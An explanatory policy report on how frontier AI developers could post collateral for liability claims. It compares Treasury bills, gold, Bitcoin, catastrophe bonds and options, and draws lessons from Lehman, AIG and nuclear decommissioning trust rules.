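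Gold has no issuer that could go bankrupt, and a beneficiary could keep it in a vault even if the payment system failed. It pays no interest, so it tends to lose appeal when safe bonds pay more. Its price can also fall in a panic, as it did between March and October 2008, when it dropped by about 30 percent, partly because investors were selling whatever they could to raise cash.

Suppose gold has a volatility of 16 percent and no correlation with the developer's fortunes. Under the formula for value at call, it keeps all its value on average. But in one failure out of ten, it would be worth less than about 80 percent of its starting price, so covering a $10 billion claim in nine failures out of ten would take about $12.4 billion of gold. The same coverage would take barely more than $10 billion of Treasury bills.

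### How AI research damaged Bitcoin

Bitcoin has no issuer either, and its price depends on cryptography rather than on data centers or sales of AI models. An owner spends Bitcoin with a secret number called a private key, which corresponds to a public key that others may be able to see. The system is safe only as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies urged organizations to switch faster to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, citing AI models' ability to solve hard mathematical problems. Bitcoin fell 31 percent, from about $59,500 on the morning of December 3 to a low of $40,810 on December 5 (VPNLab's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 on fears that AI will break its cryptography* (2026)). The low was about half the November 4 price (Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000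 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026)). A developer that had pledged $10 billion of Bitcoin in early November would have had collateral worth about $5 billion a month later.

Later on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but said these were not an immediate threat to the public. Bitcoin recovered to $44,600 (凤凰网科技, *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈*, 2026, relaying CoinDesk) and was at around $46,500 by December 7 (Tangermann, *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography*, 2026). The fall therefore followed the agencies' warning and the rumors around it, and the companies' statement seems to have calmed the market a little.

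Fears about cryptography caused only part of the month's loss, since the price had already fallen by roughly a quarter between November 4 and the morning of December 3. Borrowing made the final drop worse, because exchanges closed $4.48 billion of traders' positions within 24 hours. There is no public evidence that anyone has broken Bitcoin's own cryptography. The British bank Standard Chartered estimates that about 2 million coins are in wallets whose public keys are exposed. It considers the problem solvable but expects the repair to be slow because nobody is in charge of Bitcoin.

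A beneficiary has as much reason to worry about the source of the bad news as about the size of the fall. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries while testing unreleased models. If either had pledged Bitcoin, its own research would have reduced the value of its collateral, and it would have known about the danger before the beneficiary did. Bitcoin would then have carried specific wrong-way risk, even though no AI company issues it. Other assets could turn out to have similar links. Even an office building let to law firms could lose value if the developer's new model did much of the tenants' work.

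### How a catastrophe bond works

A catastrophe bond pays out only after a disaster, but the money for the payout is set aside from the start. *A Comprehensive Overview of the Insurance-Linked Securities Market*, from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, gives the example of an insurer with 5 percent of Florida's home insurance market. The insurer wants protection against any hurricane that costs the whole industry more than $5 billion, up to a limit of $10 billion.

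The insurer sets up a separate company, which sells $250 million of three-year bonds to investors. The company puts their money in a trust, which invests it in a Treasury bill fund. The insurer pays a premium of 6 percent of the cover, or $15 million a year, and investors receive this along with the interest on the trust's assets. If no hurricane is large enough to trigger a payout within three years, they get their $250 million back. If a hurricane costs the industry $7.5 billion, the trust pays the insurer $125 million and the investors lose half their money.

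The hurricane cannot make the trust insolvent, because the trust never owes more than it holds. The investors accept the risk of loss because they earn more than they expect to lose. In the example, the premium is four times the average loss of 1.5 percent a year. NAIC gives a usual range of two to five times.

A catastrophe bond can pay even after the company it covers goes bankrupt. The California utility PG&E used one in 2018 to obtain $200 million of cover against its liability for wildfires. Its power lines started the Camp Fire that November, and PG&E filed for bankruptcy two months later. The trade publication Artemis records that the bond paid the full $200 million in 2020, but the cover was far too small. PG&E had warned that its wildfire liabilities could exceed $30 billion.

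### A catastrophe bond for AI

In January 2026, Daniel Reti proposed in AI Frontiers that frontier AI developers sponsor such bonds. The developer would pay the premium, which Reti calls a coupon, and the investors' money would be held in safe assets that are easy to sell.

Nobody knows how likely a covered AI disaster is. Reti assumes an average loss of 2 percent a year and adds four to six times that amount as the investors' reward:

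2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

By NAIC's measure, this is five to seven times the expected loss, at or above the top of the usual range. That seems reasonable for a risk with no history, but the 2 percent is a guess and the result depends entirely on it. If investors thought the true figure was 5 percent, the same formula would give 25 to 35 percent.

Reti supposes that five developers would each pay about $10 million a year. Together, the $50 million would support between $350 million of cover (at 14 percent) and $500 million (at 10 percent). The higher figure is half the property damage that would count as a catastrophe under the Future of Life Institute's model bill. Reti thinks the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, especially if regulators made cover compulsory.

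Reti concedes that an event bad enough to trigger the bonds would probably also bring down AI shares. Suppose a pension fund owns $1 billion of AI shares and $100 million of these bonds. A disaster halves the value of the shares and triggers the bonds in full, so the fund loses $600 million. The victims still collect $100 million, because that money has been in safe assets since the fund bought the bonds.

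The investors bear the wrong-way risk, and the developer pays them for it through a higher coupon. Reti suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but they would probably pass some of the cost on to the developer through the coupon.

If a failing developer stopped paying the bond's coupon, the cover would probably end, even though the developer's models might still be in use. Paying three years' coupons at the start would prevent this. The contract should also name the victims' fund as the recipient, or the payout might go to the developer's other creditors.

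Payment can be slow, depending on the trigger. According to Artemis, World Bank pandemic bonds began paying within about three weeks of their trigger in 2020, and a bond for Mexican earthquakes paid in five weeks. Bonds that depend on an insurer's actual losses have often taken more than a year to pay, and two from 2016 took about 53 months. Reti discusses triggers based on a measurable event, industry-wide losses or a court award, and favors combining them. For example, a technical failure could move the money into escrow, and a court ruling could release it. Victims would know the money was safe but might still wait years for the ruling.

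A catastrophe bond also deters less than a developer's own deposit, because investors rather than the developer lose the money. To restore some of the incentive, Reti would tie the coupon to an independent safety score. The difference between a 10 and a 14 percent coupon is $4 million a year on $100 million of cover, which a frontier developer would hardly notice, but $400 million a year on $10 billion.

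### The catastrophe bonds that failed with Lehman Brothers

In 2008, four catastrophe bonds ran into trouble although no catastrophe had triggered them. Investors in such bonds expected interest based on Libor, the rate at which large banks said they could borrow from one another. Treasury bills usually paid less, so the trusts holding the bonds' collateral bought riskier assets and signed a total return swap with a unit of Lehman Brothers. Lehman managed the assets, paid the trusts the Libor-based interest and promised to make up any fall in the assets' value.

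Insurance Times reported after the collapse that some of the money had gone into debt linked to subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit. The mortgage crisis lowered the value of this debt and helped ruin Lehman, so Lehman's promise failed when the trusts needed it. The bonds covered natural disasters, but their collateral had general wrong-way risk from the housing market.

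Artemis lists the following losses.

| Bond | Sponsor | Size | Investors' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajax Re | Aspen | $100 million | $72 million |
| Carillon | Munich Re | $51 million | $31 million |
| Willow Re | Allstate | $250 million | $10 million |
| Newton Re | Catlin | $150 million | $4 million |

These figures are approximate. The NAIC wrote that no public information existed on the size of the losses, and Artemis' *Lehman Brothers related catastrophe bonds on credit watch* gives Carillon's size as $84.5 million. Even so, all four bonds had the same guarantor, but two lost most of their money and two lost very little, which suggests that the assets in the trusts mattered at least as much as Lehman's failure.

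NAIC gives four other reasons for the losses besides Lehman's bankruptcy. Some assets became impossible to sell at a reasonable price, and the trusts had invested too much in too few assets. The contracts did not require Lehman to add collateral as prices fell. Some assets also matured later than the bonds. Artemis' *Lehman linked catastrophe bond Newton Re Ltd. defaults on final payment* reports that some investors accepted the assets themselves instead of cash when Newton Re came due in January 2011.

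If a hurricane or earthquake had triggered one of these bonds after Lehman failed, the sponsor would have been short of money too. Insurance Times also complained that anyone buying the bonds from another investor could not find out what the trust owned.

The arrangement had saved very little. Evans (2009), in *Cat Bond Market Still Seeking Collateral Solution*, quoted a banker at BNP Paribas who called it "a flawed decision to save 5 or 10 basis points". Ten basis points (0.1%) on Ajax Re's $100 million is $100,000 a year, and the investors lost 720 times that amount.

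Nobody issued a new catastrophe bond for six months. When sales resumed in February 2009, some deals still used a swap but had strict rules for monitoring the collateral, which was mostly debt guaranteed by the US government. Others had no swap with a bank. Allianz used notes from KfW, Germany's state development bank, Swiss Re used World Bank notes, and the insurer USAA used money market funds. Swap-backed bonds disappeared after 2009, and funds that buy Treasury debt came to back more than 60 percent of deals (Artemis' *The death of the total return swap*).

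Collateral losses since then have been tiny. Artemis lists two in 2014, of $28,375 on a $150 million bond and $20,242 on a $100 million bond.

But investors still wanted higher returns. Insurance Insider ILS's *Cat bond structurers move to IBRD notes* reports that issuers increasingly chose World Bank debt after US Libor rates rose in 2016. World Bank debt is still very safe collateral. A developer with $10 billion on deposit could earn an extra $10 million a year for every ten basis points of yield, so it would have good reason to ask for collateral a little riskier than Treasury bills.

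### Assets that gain when AI companies fail

Right-way collateral would gain value as the firm that posted it came closer to default. The simplest example is a put option, which gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. If the share falls far below that price, the option becomes valuable.

Suppose AI shares trade at $100 with 60 percent volatility. At an interest rate of 4.1 percent, the standard option-pricing formula gives the following prices for one-year puts. The two lowest share prices come from the earlier worked examples of a developer's failure and an AI disaster.

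| | Right to sell at $100 | Right to sell at $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the option | $21.15 | $2.15 |
| Payout if shares fall to $75 | $25 | nothing |
| Payout if shares fall to $33 | $67 | $17 |
| Payout if shares fall to $17 | $83 | $33 |
| Yearly cost of a $10 billion payout at $17 | $2.5 billion | $0.65 billion |

The cheaper option looks affordable, but it pays out only if AI shares lose more than half their value, so it would be worthless after most single-firm failures and after a breach in a boom. Real prices would also be higher than the formula's estimates, since sellers usually charge extra for protection against a crash.

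The seller of the options must also be able to pay. Exchange-traded options go through a clearing house, which collects collateral from sellers as prices move. A private deal with one bank would be riskier, particularly if the bank had also lent to AI companies. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that Lehman's bankruptcy had lasted about eight times as long as the typical 14 months, and that some creditors sold their claims to hedge funds instead of waiting. A victims' fund with options from a failed bank could also have to choose between waiting and selling its claim.

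A credit default swap is more closely tied to the developer. The buyer pays a regular fee, and if a named company defaults on its debt, the seller makes up the debt's loss of value. After Lehman failed, an auction valued its bonds at 8.625 cents on the dollar, so sellers paid 91.375 cents on each dollar of protection (*Lehman recovery rate set at 8.625%*). If a developer's debt would be worth 40 cents on the dollar after a default, a $10 billion payout would require about $16.7 billion of protection. With a 2 percent chance of default each year, the sellers' expected loss would be $200 million a year, and they would charge more than that. The swap would pay nothing if the developer caused a disaster but stayed solvent.

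Both contracts also create bad incentives because they pay out when a company does badly. Buyers of credit default swaps do not have to own the company's debt, as Insurance Journal explained in 2008, so they can profit from its failure without having lost anything. A regulator that owned puts on AI shares would make money whenever the shares fell, and it could cause a fall by announcing an investigation, so people would question its motives even if it were honest.

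The contract could instead return any gains to the developer unless the beneficiary had a valid claim. The developer would then hold an asset that gained value in a crash, which would reduce the penalty for causing one. It might also buy options while it knew about a dangerous flaw that investors did not know about. An independent trustee could limit trading on inside knowledge by buying and managing the options on a fixed schedule, but the developer would still gain from a crash.

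### What it costs to lock up $10 billion

Treasury bills have no such problems, but they tie up money. The yearly cost is the amount multiplied by the gap between the developer's cost of capital, which is the return its investors require, and the interest on the bills. Assume a cost of capital of 12 percent. With bills at 4.06 percent, the cost is

$10 billion × (12% − 4.06%) = $794 million a year

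| Cost of capital | Interest on the bills | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | $406 million | $444 million |
| 12% | $406 million | $794 million |
| 20% | $406 million | $1.59 billion |

The first row uses the interest rate on the junior debt in the June 2026 deal for Anthropic's chips. That debt has a claim on the chips, so unsecured borrowing would probably cost more. The middle figure is about 1.7 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue as of May 2026.

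The result is close to what the alternatives would cost. Puts that paid $10 billion in a disaster would cost at least $0.65 billion a year, and the cheaper kind would pay only after an AI disaster or a severe sector crash. At Reti's prices, $10 billion of catastrophe cover would cost $1.0 billion to $1.4 billion a year, if investors would sell that much. The bills would cost about $1.0 billion a year on the same basis, including $200 million for the 2 percent yearly chance of losing them. The bills would also back a safety commitment, which a catastrophe bond would not.

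Economists would dispute the 12 percent. Investors want a high return from an AI developer because its business is risky, but $10 billion of Treasury bills carries little risk. Adding the bills makes the company's assets safer on average, so its investors should accept a lower overall return. On this view, the real costs are taxes, the fees for raising the money and the chance of losing the deposit. Losing the deposit is not a cost to society, because the victims would bear that loss if there were no deposit.

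This argument is strongest for a developer that can raise as much money as it wants. If investors will provide only a fixed amount, every dollar held in bills is a dollar not spent on chips, and the cost is whatever those chips would have earned. Anthropic's share sale raised about $81 billion in November 2026, so $10 billion would have been about an eighth of the proceeds. A smaller developer might be unable to make the same deposit.

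### Whether the money would do more good elsewhere

A developer could object that it would otherwise spend this money on safety. Reti estimates that frontier developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance, so a yearly cost of $794 million could exceed one developer's whole safety budget.

How much the deposit reduces safety work depends on what the developer would otherwise do with the money. If the developer spends 5 percent of its budget on safety, and the deposit reduces all its spending in proportion, safety work loses about $40 million a year and everything else loses about $750 million. A developer under pressure might cut safety first, but a regulator could forbid that more easily than it could recover $10 billion from a bankrupt company. The contract could also direct the interest on the bills, about $400 million a year, to independent safety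 research, which would raise the developer's yearly cost to $1.2 billion.

The objection that posting collateral slows growth is harder to answer. Slower growth delays useful products, and if only some developers have to post collateral, customers may move to rivals that take the same risks without posting any. A rule that covered every frontier developer would reduce this problem within one country but not between countries. But part of a developer's growth may depend on other people bearing the risk of its accidents. If a training run is profitable only when the developer does not have to set aside money for the harm it could cause, the lost growth is a weak argument against requiring collateral.

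## Rules on eligible assets, haircuts and top-ups

A developer that does not want to keep its money in Treasury bills will offer other assets, or will later ask to exchange the bills for something that earns more. The collateral contract therefore has to specify which assets the beneficiary accepts, how much of their value counts, and when the developer must add more. Banks and nuclear power companies already follow rules like these.

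### What the Basel standard accepts

The main international model is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Margin requirements*, which sets minimum terms for derivatives that two parties trade without a clearing house. It applies to financial firms and the most important non-financial ones. It would not cover a developer's pledge to a victims' fund, but a regulator could copy its terms for such a pledge.

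Under the standard, collateral should be easy to sell and, after a haircut, should hold its value in a crisis. Its value should not "exhibit a significant correlation with the creditworthiness of the counterparty", so firms should refuse securities issued by the counterparty or a related company. The collateral must also be reasonably diversified, without too much in any one issuer, type of issuer or type of asset.

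The last column of the table shows how much of each asset would back a $10 billion claim.

| Asset | Haircut | Needed for a $10 billion claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in the same currency | 0% | $10.0 billion |
| High-quality government bonds, under one year | 0.5% | $10.1 billion |
| High-quality government bonds, one to five years | 2% | $10.2 billion |
| High-quality government bonds, over five years | 4% | $10.4 billion |
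| High-quality corporate bonds, under one year | 1% | $10.1 billion |
| High-quality corporate bonds, one to five years | 4% | $10.4 billion |
| High-quality corporate bonds, over five years | 8% | $10.9 billion |
| Shares in major stock indices | 15% | $11.8 billion |
| Gold | 15% | $11.8 billion |

Collateral in a different currency from the debt takes an additional haircut of 8 percentage points. Firms may instead calculate haircuts with their own models if supervisors approve. The standard advises keeping haircuts high in good times so that nobody has to raise them suddenly in a crisis.

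The table is too generous to AI developers. It applies the same 15 percent haircut to every share in a major index, including Nvidia's, which fell 25 percent in November 2026 alone. A supervisor who applied the correlation test would probably refuse Nvidia shares from an AI developer, but the test has no numerical threshold, and someone who only looked up the haircut would accept them.

The haircuts also come from bank capital rules that assume the holder revalues the collateral every day and can sell it within about ten trading days. At the 60 percent volatility assumed earlier, AI-sector shares lose about 25 percent or more in the worst 1 percent of ten-day periods, and at least 79 percent in the worst 1 percent of years. A victims' fund that has to wait a year for a court ruling without top-ups needs a haircut closer to 79 percent.

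### How nuclear trusts limit investment in the industry

American nuclear companies must save money to dismantle their reactors and clean up the sites after they close, and they usually put it in a trust. State officials who set electricity prices used to oversee most of these trusts, but many lost that role when states deregulated electricity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, therefore wrote its own limits on the trusts' investments in 2002.

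Section 50.75(h)(1) of the NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning* bars a decommissioning trust from investing in securities of the company that holds the license, "any other owner or operator of any nuclear power reactor", or their affiliates. It also bars the trust from buying a mutual fund that has at least 50 percent of its money in such companies. The trust may hold index funds and other funds from outside the nuclear sector, but no more than 10 percent of its assets may be "indirectly invested" in reactor owners.

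The NRC wanted to stop nuclear companies from "solely investing their nuclear decommissioning funds in each other's securities", according to the Federal Register (2002). Some companies objected that the ban would lower their returns, and one complained that it implied nuclear power was a risky investment. The NRC replied that it was only asking for diversification, and added the 10 percent allowance. The wording of the rule allows only indirect holdings, although the NRC's explanation could be read to mean that the allowance covers shares a trust buys directly.

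These limits apply to companies that must sell electricity at market prices. For utilities whose prices the government still regulates, a federal energy rule in the Code of Federal Regulations bars only the utility's own securities, again with an exception for index and mutual funds. That rule would allow two utilities to hold each other's shares.

The NRC has struggled to enforce its limits. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC’s Oversight of the Adequacy of Decommissioning Trust Funds* (2021) found that the agency neither monitored the trusts' investments nor required companies to report them. NRC staff said they relied on other regulators, but the auditors found no agreement between the NRC and any of those regulators.

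The staff then spent two years looking for a way to check compliance. Lubinski (2023) explained in *Status of Recommendation Number 4* that the Federal Reserve and the federal energy regulator could not help, and that a large trust company said it could not report on compliance. The staff stopped looking, though it can still inspect a trust. Virkar (2023), in *Status of Recommendations*, accepted this on the Inspector General's behalf and closed the matter.

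Inspections catch some misuse of decommissioning trust funds. An assessment by the firm Crowe for the NRC Office of the Inspector General lists four violations that NRC inspectors identified in 2023 and 2024, in which companies had spent trust money on work unrelated to decommissioning.

### A similar exclusion for AI developers

A contract for AI developers could follow the nuclear rule, but it would have to exclude more than competitors, because a developer's failure can also hurt its suppliers, investors and lenders. The examples below are for a pledge by Anthropic.

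| Assets to exclude | Reason | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Securities of the developer and its affiliates | They lose value as the developer fails | Anthropic's shares and bonds |
| Securities of other frontier developers and their parent companies | One disaster or new law can hurt them all | OpenAI, Alphabet |
| Securities of companies that supply, house or guarantee its computing | They lose a customer and may have to pay its debts | Broadcom, Fluidstack |
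| Securities of its large investors and lenders | They lose what they put in | Alphabet, Apollo, Blackstone |
| Securities of other companies that depend on AI spending | A sector crash cuts their sales | Nvidia, CoreWeave |
| Funds with a large share of their money in any of these companies | They hold the same risk indirectly | A chip-index fund |
| Chips, computing contracts and cloud credits | The best buyers are other AI companies | Leased Google chips |
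| Derivatives and notes that lose value when any of these assets do | They would offer a way around the rule | A bank note tied to Nvidia's share price |

The contract would also need thresholds. As an illustration, it might exclude any supplier that earns more than 10 percent of its revenue from frontier developers and any investor that owns more than 5 percent of one. Companies could arrange to stay just below whatever thresholds it set. Someone would also have to update the list of excluded companies often, because a chipmaker with no link to a developer today could guarantee that developer's debts next month.

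The nuclear rule's 10 percent allowance for indirect holdings would be much tighter for AI. Reactor owners make up a small part of a broad stock index, so a nuclear trust can put most or all of its money in an index fund. If AI companies make up 20 percent of the index, the fund can be at most half of the collateral, and if they make up 40 percent, at most a quarter.

A short list of permitted assets would be simpler, because a contract that allows only cash and Treasury bills doesn't need to define "AI company". However, the developer then bears the full cost of tying up the money. With either kind of list, the custodian should report every holding to the beneficiary each month, so that the beneficiary doesn't end up in the NRC's position.

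### How haircuts and top-ups work

If the contract does accept AI shares, a haircut and a duty to top up can make them safer. With a haircut h, the developer must keep collateral with a market value of

claim / (1 − h)

Suppose the claim is $10 billion and the haircut is 50 percent. The developer pledges 200 million AI-sector shares at $100 each, or $20 billion, and the beneficiary counts half of that. Whenever the counted value falls below $10 billion, the developer must make up the difference in cash, which counts in full, or in more shares, which count at half their price.

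| Share price | Market value of the original shares | Counted value | Top-up if always in cash | Top-up if always in shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $20 billion | $10 billion | none | none |
| $80 | $16 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion | $4.0 billion |
| $60 | $12 billion | $6 billion | $2 billion | $5.0 billion |
| $40 | $8 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion | $6.7 billion |
| $20 | $4 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $10.0 billion |

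A developer that tops up its collateral with cash adds $8 billion in total, while one that uses shares adds almost $26 billion, more than the original pledge, because the shares it added earlier also keep falling in value.

The haircut protects the beneficiary when the developer misses a top-up. Suppose the developer has made its earlier top-ups in cash but fails when the shares reach $20, before paying the one then due. The beneficiary has $4 billion of shares and $6 billion of cash, exactly enough to cover the $10 billion claim. If the developer also missed the top-up at $40, the beneficiary has $8 billion in total. If it never made any top-ups, the beneficiary has only the $4 billion of shares. A 50 percent haircut therefore covers a fall in the share price of up to 50 percent since the last top-up the developer paid.

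Top-ups recreate the dilemma regulators faced in the coal bankruptcies, because the developer owes the largest top-ups after a long fall in AI shares, when it is least able to pay.

### AIG's collateral calls in 2008

The insurer AIG stopped guaranteeing new CDOs in 2005 but still faced collateral demands in September 2008. Its credit default swaps covered about $78 billion of these mortgage-based securities, and it had to post collateral to the swaps' buyers, mostly banks, as the securities lost value.

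*AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2014) describes AIG's contracts with Goldman Sachs, which covered $17.1 billion of securities. Goldman could demand collateral only once losses passed 4 percent, as long as AIG kept a credit rating in the AA range. If a downgrade removed that threshold, Goldman could demand up to about $680 million more, even if market prices had not changed. AIG's contracts with Merrill Lynch had an 8 percent threshold, which also shrank if AIG's rating fell.

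| Date in 2008 | Collateral demanded | Collateral posted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | $15.8 billion | $13.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| July 31 | $19.3 billion | $14.4 billion | $4.9 billion |
| August 31 | $22.2 billion | $17.5 billion | $4.7 billion |
| September 12 | $23.4 billion | $18.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| September 15 | $32.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $12.4 billion |
| September 16 | $33.9 billion | $22.4 billion | $11.4 billion |

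Collateral demands on AIG jumped by $8.6 billion between Friday, September 12, and Monday, September 15, when all three main rating agencies downgraded the company. Société Générale accounted for $5.6 billion of the increase.

AIG's *Form 10-K* for 2008 describes how the company's other sources of money failed at the same time. The parent company started July with $17.6 billion of cash. On September 15, it paid out $5.2 billion to firms that were ending a separate securities-lending arrangement, and it could not raise new short-term debt. Its share price had fallen from $22.76 on September 8 to $12.14 on September 12, which helped defeat its attempt to raise capital that weekend. On the day of the downgrades, the price dropped to $4.76. AIG estimated that the downgrades would require more than $20 billion, but it had to find about $32 billion in the next 15 days or so.

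AIG still had about $1 trillion of assets. But its insurance subsidiaries owned most of the cash and liquid assets, and their regulators restricted transfers to the rest of the group, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008*. A developer could be in a similar position if it had already pledged its chips and customer payments to lenders.

On September 16, after a private plan for a $75 billion loan failed, AIG's board accepted a loan from the New York Fed. AIG borrowed about $37 billion over the next six days.

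The top-ups protected the banks fairly well. By September 16, the banks had received two-thirds of what they had demanded, and they could have kept it if AIG had gone bankrupt. They would have been ordinary unsecured creditors for the rest. But their demands also helped push AIG toward bankruptcy, which public money prevented.

AIG and its customers also disagreed about prices, because the securities rarely traded. Goldman Sachs began cutting its valuations sharply in July 2007, and its first demand for collateral was for $1.8 billion (Goldman Sachs' *Responses to FCIC Requests*). Goldman maintains that its valuations were more careful than other firms' and that it bought protection against the amounts AIG had not paid, though it had an obvious interest in defending its conduct. A pledge of chips could cause similar disputes, because published rental prices for the same chip can differ by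 more than 25%. The contract should name one price source and a person to decide the price if that source stops publishing.

### A larger haircut from the start

The beneficiary could avoid relying on top-ups by asking for more collateral at signing. In the worked example, it would need $50 billion of shares, a haircut of 80 percent, to cover the claim at a share price of $20.

This may be only a small burden if the developer planned to keep the shares anyway. But few developers are likely to own $50 billion of other companies' shares, and one that does may want to sell some to pay for chips. Even a large haircut also gives no protection if the asset becomes worthless, so it doesn't solve the problem of a developer pledging its own shares.

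A contract that lets the developer withdraw any surplus can undo the protection. If the shares double to $200, the 500 million pledged shares are worth $100 billion and the developer can take half of them back. If the price then falls to $20, the remaining 250 million are worth only $5 billion. The contract could prevent this by forbidding withdrawals until the promise expires, but the developer would then be unable to use the surplus, even as it grew.

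### Converting shares into cash while prices are high

The contract could instead require an independent trustee to sell some of the pledged shares when prices rise, and put the proceeds into Treasury bills. Suppose the 200 million shares in the original pledge rise from $100 to $150. The trustee sells 67 million of them for $10 billion. If the price then collapses to $20, the beneficiary has $10 billion of bills and $2.7 billion of shares. Without the sale, it would have had $4 billion.

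The developer gives up future gains on the shares it sells. If the price rises to $300, those 67 million shares would have been worth $20 billion, so the sale costs the developer $10 billion plus any tax. It may agree more readily if the trustee sells only enough shares to cover the claim. The other 133 million shares, worth $20 billion at the time of the sale, would still make a breach during a boom expensive.

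Conversion fails if the price never rises before the crash. A fixed schedule, such as selling a tenth of the shares every month, does not depend on a boom, but it leaves the beneficiary exposed for most of the first year. Legal limits can also prevent sales. Shareholders often agree not to sell for some months after a company's listing. A developer that knows of an unannounced problem at a supplier cannot lawfully choose that moment to sell the supplier's shares, though having the trustee sell on a fixed schedule reduces this problem. Large sales may also push down the price.

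### Earlier and smaller demands

Top-ups are easier to pay if they start sooner and come in smaller amounts. AIG's credit rating was a poor trigger because the agencies downgraded the company only after its shares had lost 79 percent in a week. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision discourages such "cliff-edge" triggers, which cause large, sudden demands, and wants extra margin to build up gradually. In the worked example, the developer could add $500 million for every $5 fall in the share price instead of $2 billion for every $20.

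A trigger could also depend on the developer's cash. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a month more than it earns and must add $10 billion of collateral when its cash runs low. If the trigger is 18 months of cash, the developer has $18 billion and can pay, leaving enough for eight months. If the trigger is six months, it has only $6 billion and cannot pay. A cash trigger would need monthly figures checked by an auditor to avoid relying on old accounts, as the coal self-bond tests did.

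Early triggers for top-ups produce false alarms. In the earlier example of a $10 billion pledge of Anthropic shares, a rule requiring the company to restore any loss of more than 20 percent would have made it add about $3.4 billion, although the shares recovered within two weeks. A developer that has to keep billions of dollars ready for such swings has less to spend on its business, so it might prefer to post Treasury bills from the start.

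No price trigger helps much if an AI disaster halves share prices overnight. If the developer's lenders use the same trigger, they will all make their demands on the same day. Officials may also hesitate to enforce a trigger if doing so could close the company, as Wyoming hesitated with Alpha's coal mines.

### Limits on substitution

A developer that posted safe collateral may later ask to swap it for something riskier. Under the Basel standard, both sides must agree to the exchange, and the new collateral must meet the same tests and be worth enough after the haircut. These rules may not be strict enough for a victims' fund. A developer could replace $10 billion of Treasury bills with $11.8 billion of a broad index fund and satisfy the 15 percent haircut. If AI companies made up 40 percent of the index and the crash followed the earlier example, the new collateral would be worth about $8.6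 billion.

A contract could allow a developer to replace posted shares with bills or cash, but not the reverse. Under this rule, a developer short of money could not use its safest assets to pay employees or suppliers, which could turn a temporary shortage into bankruptcy. The beneficiary might then come under heavy pressure to make an exception.

The nuclear rules offer some protection against changes of this kind. A company cannot manage its trust's investments itself, except by tracking an index. It must also give the NRC at least 30 working days' notice before changing the trust's terms in any important way, and the NRC can block the change by objecting. But the change can go ahead if the NRC does not object in time, so an overworked regulator could let a harmful change through. A contract with an AI developer could require written approval instead.

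The NRC also requires issuers of letters of credit and similar guarantees to give at least 90 days' notice if they will not renew. If the company does not provide an acceptable replacement within 30 days of that notice, the issuer must pay the full amount before the guarantee expires. The beneficiary therefore ends up with either a new guarantee or cash, though the issuer will charge for this promise.

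### Top-ups that a court can reverse

The beneficiary may have to return a top-up that the developer has paid. Under American law, a bankruptcy court can reverse a payment or pledge that an insolvent company made to a creditor in the 90 days before filing for bankruptcy. This applies if the transfer was for an existing debt and left the creditor better off than it would have been in a liquidation without the transfer. Lawyers call such a transfer a preference. The period is a year if the recipient is an insider, such as a captive insurer that the developer owns.

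If the developer in the worked example makes all four cash top-ups and files for bankruptcy with the shares at $20, the beneficiary has $4 billion of shares and $8 billion of cash. If the last two payments fall within the 90 days before the filing and the court reverses them, the beneficiary has $8 billion left for a $10 billion claim and must claim the other $2 billion as an unsecured creditor.

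McDonald and Paulson note that AIG's banks could have kept the collateral they held if AIG had gone bankrupt, because derivatives have exemptions from bankruptcy law. A regulator or victims' fund that held collateral to back a firm's safety promise probably could not rely on those exemptions.

Collateral that the developer posted at the start is much safer than a late top-up, provided the beneficiary completed the legal steps to secure its claim at the time. Selling pledged shares and keeping the proceeds is also usually safe, because the beneficiary's claim carries over to the cash. A bank can also supply the top-up through a letter of credit, because it pays with its own money. However, a court might still reverse any late collateral that the bank took from the developer in return.

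An early trigger also helps here, because the developer that adds $10 billion while it has 18 months of cash can still operate for eight months afterwards. The 90 days would normally pass before it ran out of money.
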